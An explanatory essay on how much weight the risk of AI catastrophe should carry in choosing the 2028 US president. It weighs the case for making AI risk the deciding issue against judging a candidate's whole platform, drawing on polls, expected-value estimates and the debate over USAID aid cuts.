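# How much AI risk should count in choosing a president

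## How AI risk became a question for presidential voters

US voters elect one president for a four-year term to handle issues ranging from taxes and judges to the armed forces, and they cannot choose a different candidate for each issue. Some voters and donors now ask how much their choice should depend on what a candidate would do about the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on a very large scale.

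A hypothetical voter in Pennsylvania has to choose between candidates A and B. The voter much prefers A's plans on taxes and health insurance. But B would require AI companies to submit their most capable models to outside testing before release, while A would leave the testing to the companies. The voter thinks B's rule would make a catastrophe somewhat less likely. The right choice depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how much B would lower the odds, what A's health plan is worth to the people it covers, and whether B means the promise and could carry it out. These are hard to estimate, and the voter has to weigh them all in one vote.

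### AI risk and the other AI issues

In this debate, AI risk means the chance that advanced AI causes very large harm. AI systems could escape human control. Someone could use them to carry out a mass-casualty attack, for instance by engineering a virus. A government, a company or a small group could use them to seize power. The concern is mainly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

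Much of what American politicians say about AI concerns issues other than AI risk. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists the questions that Americans are grappling with: the data centers that house AI's computers, the jobs AI may take, its place in children's education, and AI-powered surveillance in their neighborhoods. A candidate can have a detailed plan for any of these and none for AI risk. A ban on new data centers in Ohio may protect the state's water and hold down its electricity bills, but it does not require any company to find out whether its newest model could help someone make a pathogen, and the company can train that model in another state. A candidate could also support strict testing of frontier models while welcoming every new data center. The two issues are connected, since training a frontier model takes enormous computing power and a national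 halt to data center construction would limit the supply. But voters cannot safely infer a candidate's view on AI risk from the candidate's view on data centers, or the reverse.

Ratings of members of Congress suggest that the party divide on AI depends on the issue. *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (Newsweek, 2026) draws on a scorecard that rates every sitting member from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security, and data centers. The two parties' averages were close on every issue except data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. So, at least in Congress, a voter can infer something about a politician's position on data centers from their party, but very little about their position on safety.

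The same gap appeared among possible presidential candidates. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*, Otterbein and Thompson (2026) asked nearly 20 possible Democratic contenders in August 2026 whether they supported Senator Bernie Sanders's call for AI executives to stop building machines that humans cannot control. Only one answered directly. About half did not reply, and several of those who did talked about data centers and who should pay for their electricity. The reporters asked only Democrats, and Republicans might have been no readier with an answer.

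### The election, and who gets to choose what

Each party's voters pick its nominee in the primaries, a series of state contests in the first half of 2028. In the general election on 7 November 2028, voters choose 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 of them to win. Forty-eight of the 50 states give all their electors to the candidate who comes first there, so campaigns put most of their effort into the swing states, the few that either party could plausibly win. One more vote in California or Wyoming is very unlikely to change who becomes president. The electors vote in December, Congress counts their votes on 6 January, and the new president takes office on 20 January 2029 for a term that runs to January 2033. The Constitution bars Donald Trump from a third term, so neither party has a sitting president to renominate.

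The invented voter's problem is milder in a primary. Candidates of one party tend to agree on taxes, health care and abortion, so a voter who chooses among them based on AI risk gives up little on other issues. In the general election, the nominees disagree about nearly everything, and choosing B because of AI risk means losing A's health plan. A single-issue voter would accept that loss whatever its size, because a candidate's position on one issue decides their vote. Abortion and gun ownership are familiar examples of such issues in American politics.

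Donors have more options than voters. A voter gets one vote per contest, in one state, while a donor can give to several candidates, in both parties and in any state, before the first primary narrows the field. Federal law limits donations to a candidate's campaign but not to a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't donate to candidates or coordinate with them.

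Two networks of super PACs already work on AI. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that one of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Both networks run one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats.

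Donating also lets people act separately on issues that a vote combines. Someone can vote for A because of health care and, in the same month, donate to a group that presses A's party on AI. Unlike voting, though, donating uses money that could have gone to a food bank or to AI safety research.

### From one mention in 2024 to the 2026 midterms

AI barely figured in the 2024 presidential race. In her debate with Donald Trump on 10 September 2024, Kamala Harris spoke of investing in American technology "so that we win the race on AI, on quantum computing". In earlier general-election debates, no presidential nominee had brought up AI, according to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024). Ben Guarino, the editor who wrote that article, explained in the Scientific American podcast *AI in the Election Is about More Than Just Misinformation* (2024)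 that he had checked the transcripts back to the Kennedy-Nixon debates of 1960. Harris's remark was about competition with China, not AI risk. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained in *Presidential Candidates Disappointingly Quiet on AI* (2024) that it was the debate's only mention of AI. The group faulted the host, ABC News, for asking no question on the subject and urged both campaigns to state their positions.

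The two campaigns took different positions on AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. In their platform, Republicans called the order dangerous and said it hindered innovation. Trump promised to repeal it, and did so on returning to office. But both candidates had expressed worry about AI. Trump had told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". At a 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain, Harris used the word "existential" for the harm a deepfake, a realistic faked image or recording, can do to the person it depicts, a much broader sense of the word than a threat of human extinction.

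The 2024 election offered a choice on the oversight of frontier AI, but hardly anyone treated it as one. AI lacked salience, meaning that it mattered little to voters when they decided, whatever they thought about it. The Center for AI Policy cited a poll in which more than eight in ten voters thought it likely that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, yet the campaigns saw no need to talk about the issue.

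Donors put money into AI politics before AI became a major issue for voters. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million, more than a year before the midterm elections for Congress. In GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, expected AI to be "background music" that fed anxieties about the economy but did not lead the campaign on its own. Electricity prices had risen 6.9% in 2025, and data centers accounted for roughly 40% of the growth in demand for power, so voters were likely to notice AI's economic effects in their utility bills.

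The issue later became much more prominent, though the focus was still the one Daponte-Smith had named. An NPR analysis that MPR News (2026) carried in September found more than $45 million in spending since January on ads that mentioned data centers. Both parties made much the same case, that data centers received too many tax breaks and raised bills. In Michigan, the Republican Senate nominee, Mike Rogers, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. In Ohio, the Democratic candidate for governor, Amy Acton, called for a conditional one. Candidates in at least 45 states mentioned AI on their campaign websites, according to a Washington Post count reported in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, and data centers accounted for the largest share of their proposals.

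AI risk played a smaller part in the ads. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep campaigning against the technology industry, sorted the ads by theme in *The AI Election* (2026). It found 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats ran ads on AI or the power of technology companies. From 2020 to 2024, it had found a total of two ads that mentioned Big Tech. The most common theme tied technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. By the group's account, warnings about the dangers of AI were among the newer and rarer messages, along with ads about protecting children and about insurers using AI to refuse health coverage.

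Possible presidential candidates followed the same pattern. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports on an analysis of nearly 30,000 social media posts and 3,868 press releases from Democrats who may run. Between January and mid-October, mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the press releases. Data centers and phone bans in schools came up most often in the releases.

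In September, the heads of leading AI companies began to warn publicly about the dangers of their own technology, and politicians had to respond to AI risk. According to Stokel-Walker, Vice President JD Vance said the executives' requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse".

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms on 3 November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) lists opposition to data centers among the forces that shaped key races. According to Stan, voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Newsweek ranked data centers among the most discussed subjects of the campaign, along with Trump's approval, affordability and corruption. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told the magazine that the election "was about costs and corruption" and described data centers as an example of both.

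### Two predictions about 2028

Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a foreign policy institute, predicted that AI policy would be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election. He made the forecast in *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay in CFR's *Future American Strategy*, published on 20 May 2026. He granted that most Americans would find it absurd. AI had been "a total nonfactor" in 2024, and it did not yet appear on Gallup's list of the issues that Americans call most important.

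Two studies had found the abilities of leading models doubling about every four months since 2024. Eight more doublings by the election would multiply them by about 250, and McGuire expects the effects on jobs, privacy and security to become personal enough that voters demand action. This last prediction is shaky, because a model can improve 250-fold on a researcher's measure without voters noticing. They would notice lost jobs soonest. McGuire also writes about hacking tools and engineered viruses, which are AI risks, but the backlash in the essay's title could happen without them.

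The day after the midterms, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, went further, declaring in *Special Edition* (Lehane, 2026) that AI was already known to be the number-one issue of 2028 and that only the form it would take was uncertain. He reads the fight over data centers as a proxy for worries about prices, corporate power and communities losing control, and expects the argument to change as more people use AI. The first question he wants candidates to answer is how they will keep AI safe and people in control, which comes close to AI risk. His employer has a large stake in the answers, and the essay is partly a pitch for the kind of candidate he wants, one who stands between AI "without speed limits" and control by a small elite.

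Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* (2026) made a similar forecast over the summer, focusing on AI's effect on jobs and incomes. All of these forecasts could be right about AI, and AI risk could still be a minor theme, as it was in the midterms. Mills and Curi note that the economy still matters most to voters, and AI could change a lot in two years. The forecasts are also about what will influence voters in 2028, not how much AI risk should influence them. People hold three broad positions on that second question.

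Some voters would put AI risk first, because a catastrophe could be permanent and would wipe out any gains from better tax or health policy. Others would judge the whole platform, weighing AI risk, perhaps heavily, alongside the economy, war and peace, and a candidate's competence and respect for the law. Still others would give AI risk little weight, because they think the danger is remote or beyond a president's power to change. Some would vote for faster development, because they expect delay to do more harm.

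## The case for putting AI risk first

People who would put AI risk first rarely lay out their reasoning in steps, but most versions rest on the same five premises:

1. Advanced AI could do more harm than anything else at issue in the election.
2. Nobody could undo that harm.
3. The next president may be in office when companies and governments make the main decisions about advanced AI.
4. That president can make the harm more or less likely.
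5. The candidates would act differently, so the danger depends on who wins.

If all five are true, the argument goes, AI risk should count for more than any other issue in choosing a president.

### Why the argument needs all five

The conclusion follows only if every premise holds. If the worst that AI could do was cause a deep recession, it would be one economic issue among several. If the damage was huge but temporary, voters could replace the president who allowed it and start repairs, as they do with a bad tax law. If the main decisions were not due until 2040, the voter in Pennsylvania could choose A for the health plan in 2028 and leave AI to a later election. If no president could reduce the risk, it would not matter to the choice, just as people don't choose a president based on the risk of a supervolcano, which could kill billions of people but which no president can stop from erupting.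 If A and B would both sign the same testing law and enforce it equally well, AI risk would give the voter no reason to prefer either of them.

The size and permanence of the harm determine how much a catastrophe would matter. Timing, presidential power and the gap between the candidates determine the risk difference, which is how much less likely a catastrophe would be under one candidate than the other. A voter has to multiply the two, so if the risk difference is zero, the product is zero however terrible the catastrophe. The argument therefore depends most on what a president can do and how the candidates differ, and those premises also have the least research behind them. Thousands of AI researchers have given numerical estimates of the danger, but almost nobody has tried to estimate how much a particular president would change it.

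Even a voter who accepts all five premises might not base their vote on AI risk. If Candidate B would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, that would save about 8,000 lives on average, and Candidate A's health plan might save more.

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Some of the 27% may not have meant their answer. Others may think that no politician can prevent extinction, in which case they have no reason to vote on it.

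### How large and how permanent the harm could be

In 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it along with an estimate by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, who put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

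These are shaky judgments. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley note that machine learning researchers' answers in an earlier survey shifted implausibly far with small changes in the wording of the questions. Shulman and Thornley rely mostly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential over the next century at 10%, and the chance that an engineered pandemic does so at 3%. He gives a full-scale nuclear war a 5% chance, though he expects humanity to recover from nearly all such wars.

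On those numbers, AI is the largest of the three dangers, but the others are close enough that a president's handling of nuclear weapons or laboratory safety belongs in the same comparison. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people make about AI risk, includes five speakers who think known threats such as nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered pathogens should come first instead.

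AI risk differs from most of what presidents handle because the harm could be permanent. Trump repealed Biden's order on AI, and a later president can restore it. Extinction can't be undone, so Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the Mila AI laboratory, treats every other effort to make society resilient as pointless if humanity dies out. But humanity would recover from some AI catastrophes, even a virus designed with AI that killed 50 million people, which would be one of the worst events in history. The argument from permanence applies best to extinction, and perhaps to a seizure of power by AI systems or by a ruler whom nobody could then remove. Other issues also involve irreversible losses, such as deaths from war or lack of medicine.

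### People alive now and future generations

Some philosophers, known as longtermists, hold that making the far future go well is a key moral priority. They think extinction would be so bad mainly because it would prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. A voter can reject that view and still put AI risk first, because a catastrophe would kill people alive today, probably including the voter.

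Shulman and Thornley estimate Americans' risk of dying in a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's figures for AI, pandemics and nuclear war together imply at least a 17% chance of such a catastrophe in the next century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since it would kill at least five of every nine people, an American's chance of dying in one is about 1% per decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident over the same period. The same calculation for AI alone gives about 0.6% per decade.

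They then ask whether it would be worth $400 billion to lower the total risk by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. That reduction would save an expected 181,500 American lives. They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the government's range, and apply a steep discount for the delay. This puts the benefit at $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans alive today.

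Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches a similar result for AI alone. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In his main scenario, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction about a decade from now, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger passes, even counting only people alive today. Giving weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises the figure to 29.5%.

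Jones's model also shows that the case for spending on AI risk depends on whether the danger can be reduced. Spending makes sense only if its effectiveness, multiplied by the value of the lives it might save, exceeds one. In the main scenario the product is three. If the spending is only a fifth as effective, the product falls to 0.6 and the right amount to spend is zero, although the danger is as great as before. In about a third of his 10 million simulations, the right amount was also zero, mostly when the risk was small and hard to reduce. Similarly, if B's testing rule would barely lower the risk, the size of the catastrophe is no reason for a voter to give up A's health plan.

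If future generations count, a tiny difference in risk between candidates could outweigh everything else on their platforms. Shulman and Thornley object that a government acting on this reasoning would cut Social Security and medical care to pay for minuscule reductions in risk, and would lose the support of most citizens. An individual voter doesn't need anyone's consent to follow the reasoning, but would have to accept almost any loss on health care or war in exchange for slightly more safety. A small mistake about which candidate was safer would also reverse the decision. The case for voting this way weakens as confidence in the danger falls. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about AI risk may make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

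Counting only people alive today can even favor building AI faster. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and a superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. In his models, a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Bostrom deliberately left out future generations, and in the discussion of the paper he wrote that he would not argue this is the correct moral view. But a voter who held that view could agree that AI was the most important issue and vote for whoever promised to build it faster.

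### Herd's case for the 2028 primaries

In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (Herd, 2026), Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, tells people who ask what they can do about the danger to elect a next president who shares their concern, "from either party". He thinks the most careful forecasts put much of the probability of the decisive developments in the 2029–2033 term. A president worried about AI could "easily slow development and force safety measures", he writes, by using executive powers without waiting for Congress.

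Herd expects public opinion to help. He cites a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll in which voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by roughly ten to one, with little difference between the parties. He therefore expects both nominees to call for caution on AI in the general election, whether or not they mean it. The real choice would come in the primaries, and the time to find or persuade candidates is from now through 2027.

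Herd's proposal is mostly a plan for influencing who runs for president and what they believe. Herd does not say how much a voter should give up on other issues to get a president who worries about AI. That question is easier to avoid in primaries, because candidates from the same party agree on so many other issues.

One commenter replied to Herd that AI would decide few primary votes, citing polls in which a third of voters put the economy first and AI was not among the leading issues. Herd conceded that he should have said the issue could become salient enough to matter if AI keeps advancing. He compared the situation to January 2020, when governments seemed unlikely to do much about COVID. Another commenter feared that a candidate who raised AI safety in a speech would make it partisan. Herd thought this was less likely in a primary, where the opponents belong to the same party, and he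 wanted advocates to concentrate on conservatives so that AI safety did not become a Democratic issue.

A third exchange made it less clear what a voter should look for. Someone asked for viable candidates who cared about AI risk and were unlikely to speed up an arms race. Another commenter went through the leading contenders in both parties and found none who clearly met both criteria. In this commenter's account, Vance expects AI to be a very big deal but has tended to dismiss safety concerns, while Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has proposed a halt to data center construction but regards AI as a bubble.

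Herd replied that Ocasio-Cortez might do good anyway, because strict rules against job losses would probably also slow the most dangerous systems. He also noted that Vance had publicly changed his mind on several important issues. But he said his biggest criterion, ahead of a candidate's position on AI, was that the president should not be a sociopath or a sadist, because such a person in control of very powerful AI could bring about a future worse than extinction.

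### The case for Harris in 2024

Shortly before the 2024 election, a group that included many people from AI safety circles applied the same reasoning to the choice between Harris and Trump. Their post on the forum LessWrong, *Why the 2024 Election Matters*, revised an article that alexlintz (2024) had published as *The case for contributing to the 2024 US election*. Several leaders of AI companies expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly any mental task, before 2030, so the winner might be in office during the decisive period. The post compared the two candidates on the qualities a president would need then.

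The post called it "unclear" which candidate better appreciated AI risk. Harris had helped secure voluntary safety commitments from companies and had said that AI might endanger humanity's existence, but she emphasized present harms more. Trump had also voiced worries, and his backers included both opponents of AI regulation and Elon Musk, who had supported a California safety bill. The post rated Trump moderately better at getting projects done and taking unusual steps, citing Operation Warp Speed, his administration's COVID vaccine program. It rated Harris much better at recognizing good arguments, respecting democratic norms and not seeking power for its own sake, and treated Trump's failings in these areas as close to disqualifying.

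A post that put AI risk first found no clear gap between the candidates in their grasp of AI risk. It did find a gap in competence, character and respect for law, which people who judge the whole platform also weigh. These traits matter for AI risk too, because AI risk includes the seizure of power. One commenter disagreed about democracy, arguing that an autocratic government could stop AI more easily because fewer people would need convincing. The reply was that the president might be the person who decides how to use AGI, and that a hunger for power is dangerous in someone with that job.

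The group also guessed at the risk difference. It gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 2032. If AGI did arrive by then, the group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 30% under Harris and 35% under Trump. By these estimates, a Harris victory would lower the overall risk by 1.25 percentage points. The post called the numbers "extremely rough and made up", and a commenter on *Why the 2024 Election Matters* found them "very shaky" and said the true gap could easily run the other way. The case for Harris on AI risk depended on the direction of that gap, which nobody in the thread could settle.

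Another writer with similar priorities favored Trump. *The EA case for Trump 2024* appeared on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for ways to do the most good and has long worried about AI. It urged readers to ignore educated Americans' distaste for Trump unless it bore directly on how his administration would affect society.

Thomas Friedman made the argument for general readers in The New York Times a week before the election. In his column, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *A Harris presidency Is the only way to stay ahead of AI* (2024), he wrote that AGI was likely to emerge within four years and that the next president would have to build a global coalition to govern it. He thought Trump lacked the intellect and temperament for that. He cited Trump's delay of more than 18 months in appointing a science adviser, his administration's mixed messages on COVID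 vaccines and his plans for tariffs on allies. He favored Harris for her background in law enforcement, her connections in Silicon Valley and her four years of work on AI policy.

Friedman's argument is milder than its headline. He called AI "a key reason" for his endorsement, not the only one. He did not claim that the harm would be permanent, and he wanted countries to control the risks while "driving incessantly forward" to collect the benefits. He did not promise a slowdown. His main source, the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, expected AGI in three to five years and said that the next president would probably have to cope with the consequences, and "certainly the one after". On that forecast, the argument applies more strongly to 2028 than to 2024. Richardson (2025), in *2028 Should Not Be AI Safety's First Foray Into Politics*, says that either the 2024 or the 2028 election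 is probably the most important in human history.

### Every interest group says the same

A reader of Herd's post raised the most awkward objection. The commenter wrote that people who worry about AI are one of countless interest groups who believe their own issue is the greatest threat in American politics, and that any successful politician has met many of these groups and learned to tune them out. The commenter added that people outside AI research cannot tell true fantastical claims from false ones, especially when so many researchers seeking grants have predicted disaster if their funding stops.

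Another commenter, who had never been an AI researcher, claimed they could tell the danger was real and gave examples of other outsiders who had become convinced. Jaan Tallinn, whose technical career was in games and peer-to-peer networking, has spent $150 million on AI safety, and the philosopher David Chalmers signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The critic was not persuaded, and asked how the commenter knew they wouldn't have taken up a similar cause if they had come across it instead. The commenter replied that over the years they had looked into overpopulation, nuclear war and global warming, and had concluded that none of them was likely to cause extinction. This is a better answer because it describes someone applying the same test to several causes and rejecting most of them, though it is still one person's account of their own judgment.

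The objection does show that strong conviction proves nothing, since every group has it. But one of the groups could still be right, and the way to find out is to check its premises against evidence from people outside it. Some such evidence exists for the danger itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) stresses that many of the leading experts who signed the 2023 statement are independent of the AI industry, so they had no product to promote. But they called for AI risk to be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, not ahead of them. Knowing how AI systems fail also does not qualify anyone to say which candidate would make them safer.

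Voters with other priorities can make the same five-premise argument. Someone who believes that abortion kills a person believes it causes irreversible harm on an enormous scale. The president nominates the judges who decide what the states may ban, and candidates usually say where they stand on abortion. In 2016 Trump said that his judges would overturn Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion nationwide, and in 2022 three justices he had appointed voted to do so. Even people who reject the premise about harm can see how the election led to that result. Nobody has yet shown as clearly how a presidential election could lower the chance of an AI catastrophe.

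## The case for judging the whole platform

A president elected for their AI policy also gets the power to start a war, appoint judges, run the health agencies and cut off aid to other countries. People who favor judging the whole platform want voters to compare the candidates' expected effects in all these areas, along with their competence and respect for law. They can still care a great deal about AI risk, and some consider it the most important single issue, but they say it shouldn't settle a vote before the voter has considered the rest.

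### Other decisions can also cost millions of lives

The case for putting AI risk first depends on the scale of the harm, but a president can also affect millions of lives through other issues. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump suspended most foreign aid by executive order. In March his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced the cancellation of 83% of the programs run by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which paid for HIV drugs, malaria control and food relief.

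*Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, The Lancet, 2025) projected that the cuts would cause 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. The researchers sorted data on 133 countries from 2001 to 2021 into four bands by how much USAID spent per person each year, from less than $2 to more than $7. Their model allowed for lasting differences between countries and adjusted for income, sanitation, health spending and other factors. Age-adjusted death rates were 15% lower in the highest band than in the lowest, and deaths from HIV/AIDS were 65% lower. Deaths from injuries, which aid should hardly affect, showed no significant link to the spending. From these results the researchers calculated that USAID had prevented 92 million deaths in 21 years.

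The researchers then ran the model forward 1,000 times for each of two futures. In one, funding stayed at its 2023 level, and in the other, it fell by 83% in 2025 and to zero from 2026. The model projected 14 million more deaths with the cuts, with a range of 8.5 million to 19.7 million. That range does not account for the possibility that a correlation in the model is not causal, which the researchers admit they cannot entirely rule out.

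Aaron Brown attacked the study in Reason's *Did USAID Really Save 90 Million Lives?* He calculated that if the world's death rate had stayed at its 2001 level, 79 million more people would have died by 2021, so USAID would have had to cause more than the entire improvement. Kobe Yank-Jacobs replied in The Argument that the world's population had aged, which would have raised the death rate if nothing else had improved. In Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026), Brown repeated the calculation with age-adjusted rates and got 160 million. That would make USAID's share 58%, which he still considers absurd. His comparison is a useful check but does not refute the study, because aid can also prevent a rise in deaths, which a comparison with the 2001 rate would miss. Without HIV drugs, AIDS might have killed far more people each year than it did in 2001.

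Brown's objections to the method are stronger. USAID spent heavily in countries that other donors also helped, so the model's estimate may include the effects of their aid. The model also adjusts for things such as piped water that USAID paid for, which can distort the result. A February 2026 study from the same two institutions linked high levels of foreign aid from all donors to a 23% lower death rate. USAID supplied only about a sixth of that aid, yet the first study had linked its spending alone to a 15% reduction, which adds to the doubts about the method.

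The newer study projected 9.4 million deaths by 2030 from cuts by all donors. CNN's *One year on from dismantling of USAID* reports that these donors include Britain, Germany and Canada. Brown calls the new figure an unacknowledged retreat from the 14 million. The older projection assumes that USAID's funding ends, while the newer one, according to *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding*, assumes that aid shrinks by 11% a year. Despite this difference, the newer study is a reason to trust the 14 million figure less.

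The researchers did not publish their code or assembled data, so *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts* used public sources to rebuild a simpler version. In some versions, more aid was associated with fewer deaths, but the link stopped being statistically significant when the author sorted countries into bands separately for each year or switched to another common type of model. The author suspected that the researchers had chosen their methods to get a strong result. A commenter replied that dropping all the control variables was bound to weaken the link, and that the original results held for too many diseases to be a fluke.

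The Center for Global Development (2025) used a more transparent method, multiplying the money cut by the lives that a dollar of aid saves. At about $3,500 per life for health aid and $17,800 for humanitarian aid, the fall in spending in fiscal 2025 implied 500,000 to 1 million deaths. Cavalcanti and colleagues had projected 1.8 million for 2025. The center did not account for other governments replacing the lost aid, as Nigeria partly did by adding $200 million to its health budget. It also assumed that the cuts hit the most effective programs as hard as the rest. The center calls any such estimate guesswork until someone collects data on the ground. But Brown, the Lancet study's harshest critic, considers both this estimate and a Boston University tracker, which puts one year's toll at about 780,000, serious attempts to get at the truth.

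So a president probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths a year through a decision that had nothing to do with AI. A voter who looked only at AI risk would have missed it. People who put AI risk first can accept this and reply that lowering the chance of human extinction by a quarter of a percentage point would save 20 million lives on average, more than the top of the Lancet study's range. The group that backed Harris in 2024 guessed that her victory would lower the risk by five times as much. The reply is sound if that guess is anywhere near right, but the group itself called its numbers made up.

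### Who decides in a crisis

No campaign plan can cover everything that AI might do during a president's term. Seth Herd writes in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* that the government acted "immediately and strongly, if capriciously" in response to claims about the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. The same administration had repealed Biden's reporting rules for AI companies, and a voter who had read its AI policy in 2024 would not have predicted a strong response.

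If events matter more than plans, voters should look for a president who takes in bad news, hires people who will deliver it and obeys the law under pressure. The group backing Harris made this argument in the first version of its article, in August 2024. It wrote that the most important factor was arguably how the candidates would respond to new evidence of danger, rather than their current positions on AI. It asked who would have the humility to change their mind, and who would govern in society's interest if given control of extremely powerful AI. The group thought Trump failed these tests because he refused to read briefings and punished people who disagreed with him.

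The traits a president needs to handle AI risk also matter in a pandemic or a standoff with a nuclear power, so a voter who judges them correctly gains on several issues at once. They are also harder to fake than a policy page, because a candidate who has held office has a record.

But people read the same record differently. The group described Trump's handling of COVID as mixed at best, citing his false and misleading statements. The essay that made the effective altruist case for Trump emphasized Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine program, which it credited with saving about 140,000 American lives. It traced the program to a 2019 report in which Trump's economic advisers argued that producing vaccines faster would prevent more infections than making them more effective. These accounts of one president in one crisis suggest that advisers matter a great deal, and that a voter's general impression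 of a candidate's character may not predict what the advisers will achieve.

Those who would put AI risk first also point out that good judgment does not help much if a president misunderstands the danger. An honest, competent president who thought AI was harmless might speed up its development. Herd wants a president who is "sincerely concerned and/or thoughtful", so he accepts part of the argument about character. But in the comments he adds that a candidate's position on AI can affect both whom they hire and what they believe. He says candidates who claim to be worried hire people who really are, and tend to come to believe what they have been saying. If he is right, a candidate's AI policy partly predicts who will advise them in office.

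### Better evidence on ordinary issues

Whole-platform voters can check many of their forecasts against evidence. The libertarian law professor Ilya Somin, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kamala Harris is a Far Lesser Evil than Donald Trump* (2024), cited estimates that Trump's planned tariffs of 10% or more on nearly all imports would cost the average family $1,350 to $3,900 a year. Economists have long studied tariffs, Trump had announced his plans, and in April 2025 he imposed a tariff of at least 10% on most imports. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe under any president, so voters have no comparable record for estimating how an AI testing rule would change the odds of one.

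People often invent numbers for the gap between two candidates, even on familiar issues. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020) complains that effective altruists, who insist on careful measurement before giving to charity, often assign a subjective value to the difference between candidates. The 2024 article for Harris, for example, put a figure on foreign aid but then assumed, "somewhat arbitrarily," that aid made up 5% of what was at stake in the election.

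Forecasts on ordinary issues can also fail badly. The same article compared the candidates on global health using their administrations' budget requests. Biden had asked Congress for $4.4 billion a year more than Trump had, so the article predicted that a Harris presidency would mean billions more in aid. The direction was right, but the article did not predict that Trump would close USAID. The essay for Trump predicted that he would undo controls on drug prices, arguing that the controls would deprive patients of new medicines. But in May 2025 he signed an order pressing drug companies to charge Americans no more than the lowest price in comparable rich countries.

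Supporters of putting AI risk first say that poor evidence is no reason to count a danger as zero. Suppose a voter thinks the choice between A and B changes the risk by 1.25 percentage points but is only 60% sure that B is the safer one. Choosing B then has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by that amount and a 40% chance of raising it, which on average lowers it by a quarter of a point. By the arithmetic above, that is still worth 20 million lives. At 50% confidence, the average benefit is zero. The voter's decision therefore depends on whether the 60% is based on evidence, such as B's record on testing laws, or only reflects a preference for B. The same question applies to a voter's confidence about tariffs, but voters have more evidence about those.

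### What voters owe to other people

A voter helps choose a president for people who had no say, including children and people in other countries. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016), Jason Brennan considers whether voters owe these people the kind of care that doctors owe patients and jurors owe defendants. Doctors must serve the patient's interests and inform themselves before acting. A doctor who treated a patient's cancer but ignored a failing heart would neglect their duty, even if the cancer was the greater danger. Likewise, the voter in Pennsylvania may owe something to a neighbor who will lose health insurance next year if B wins, and the risk of a catastrophe that may never happen does not obviously remove that obligation.

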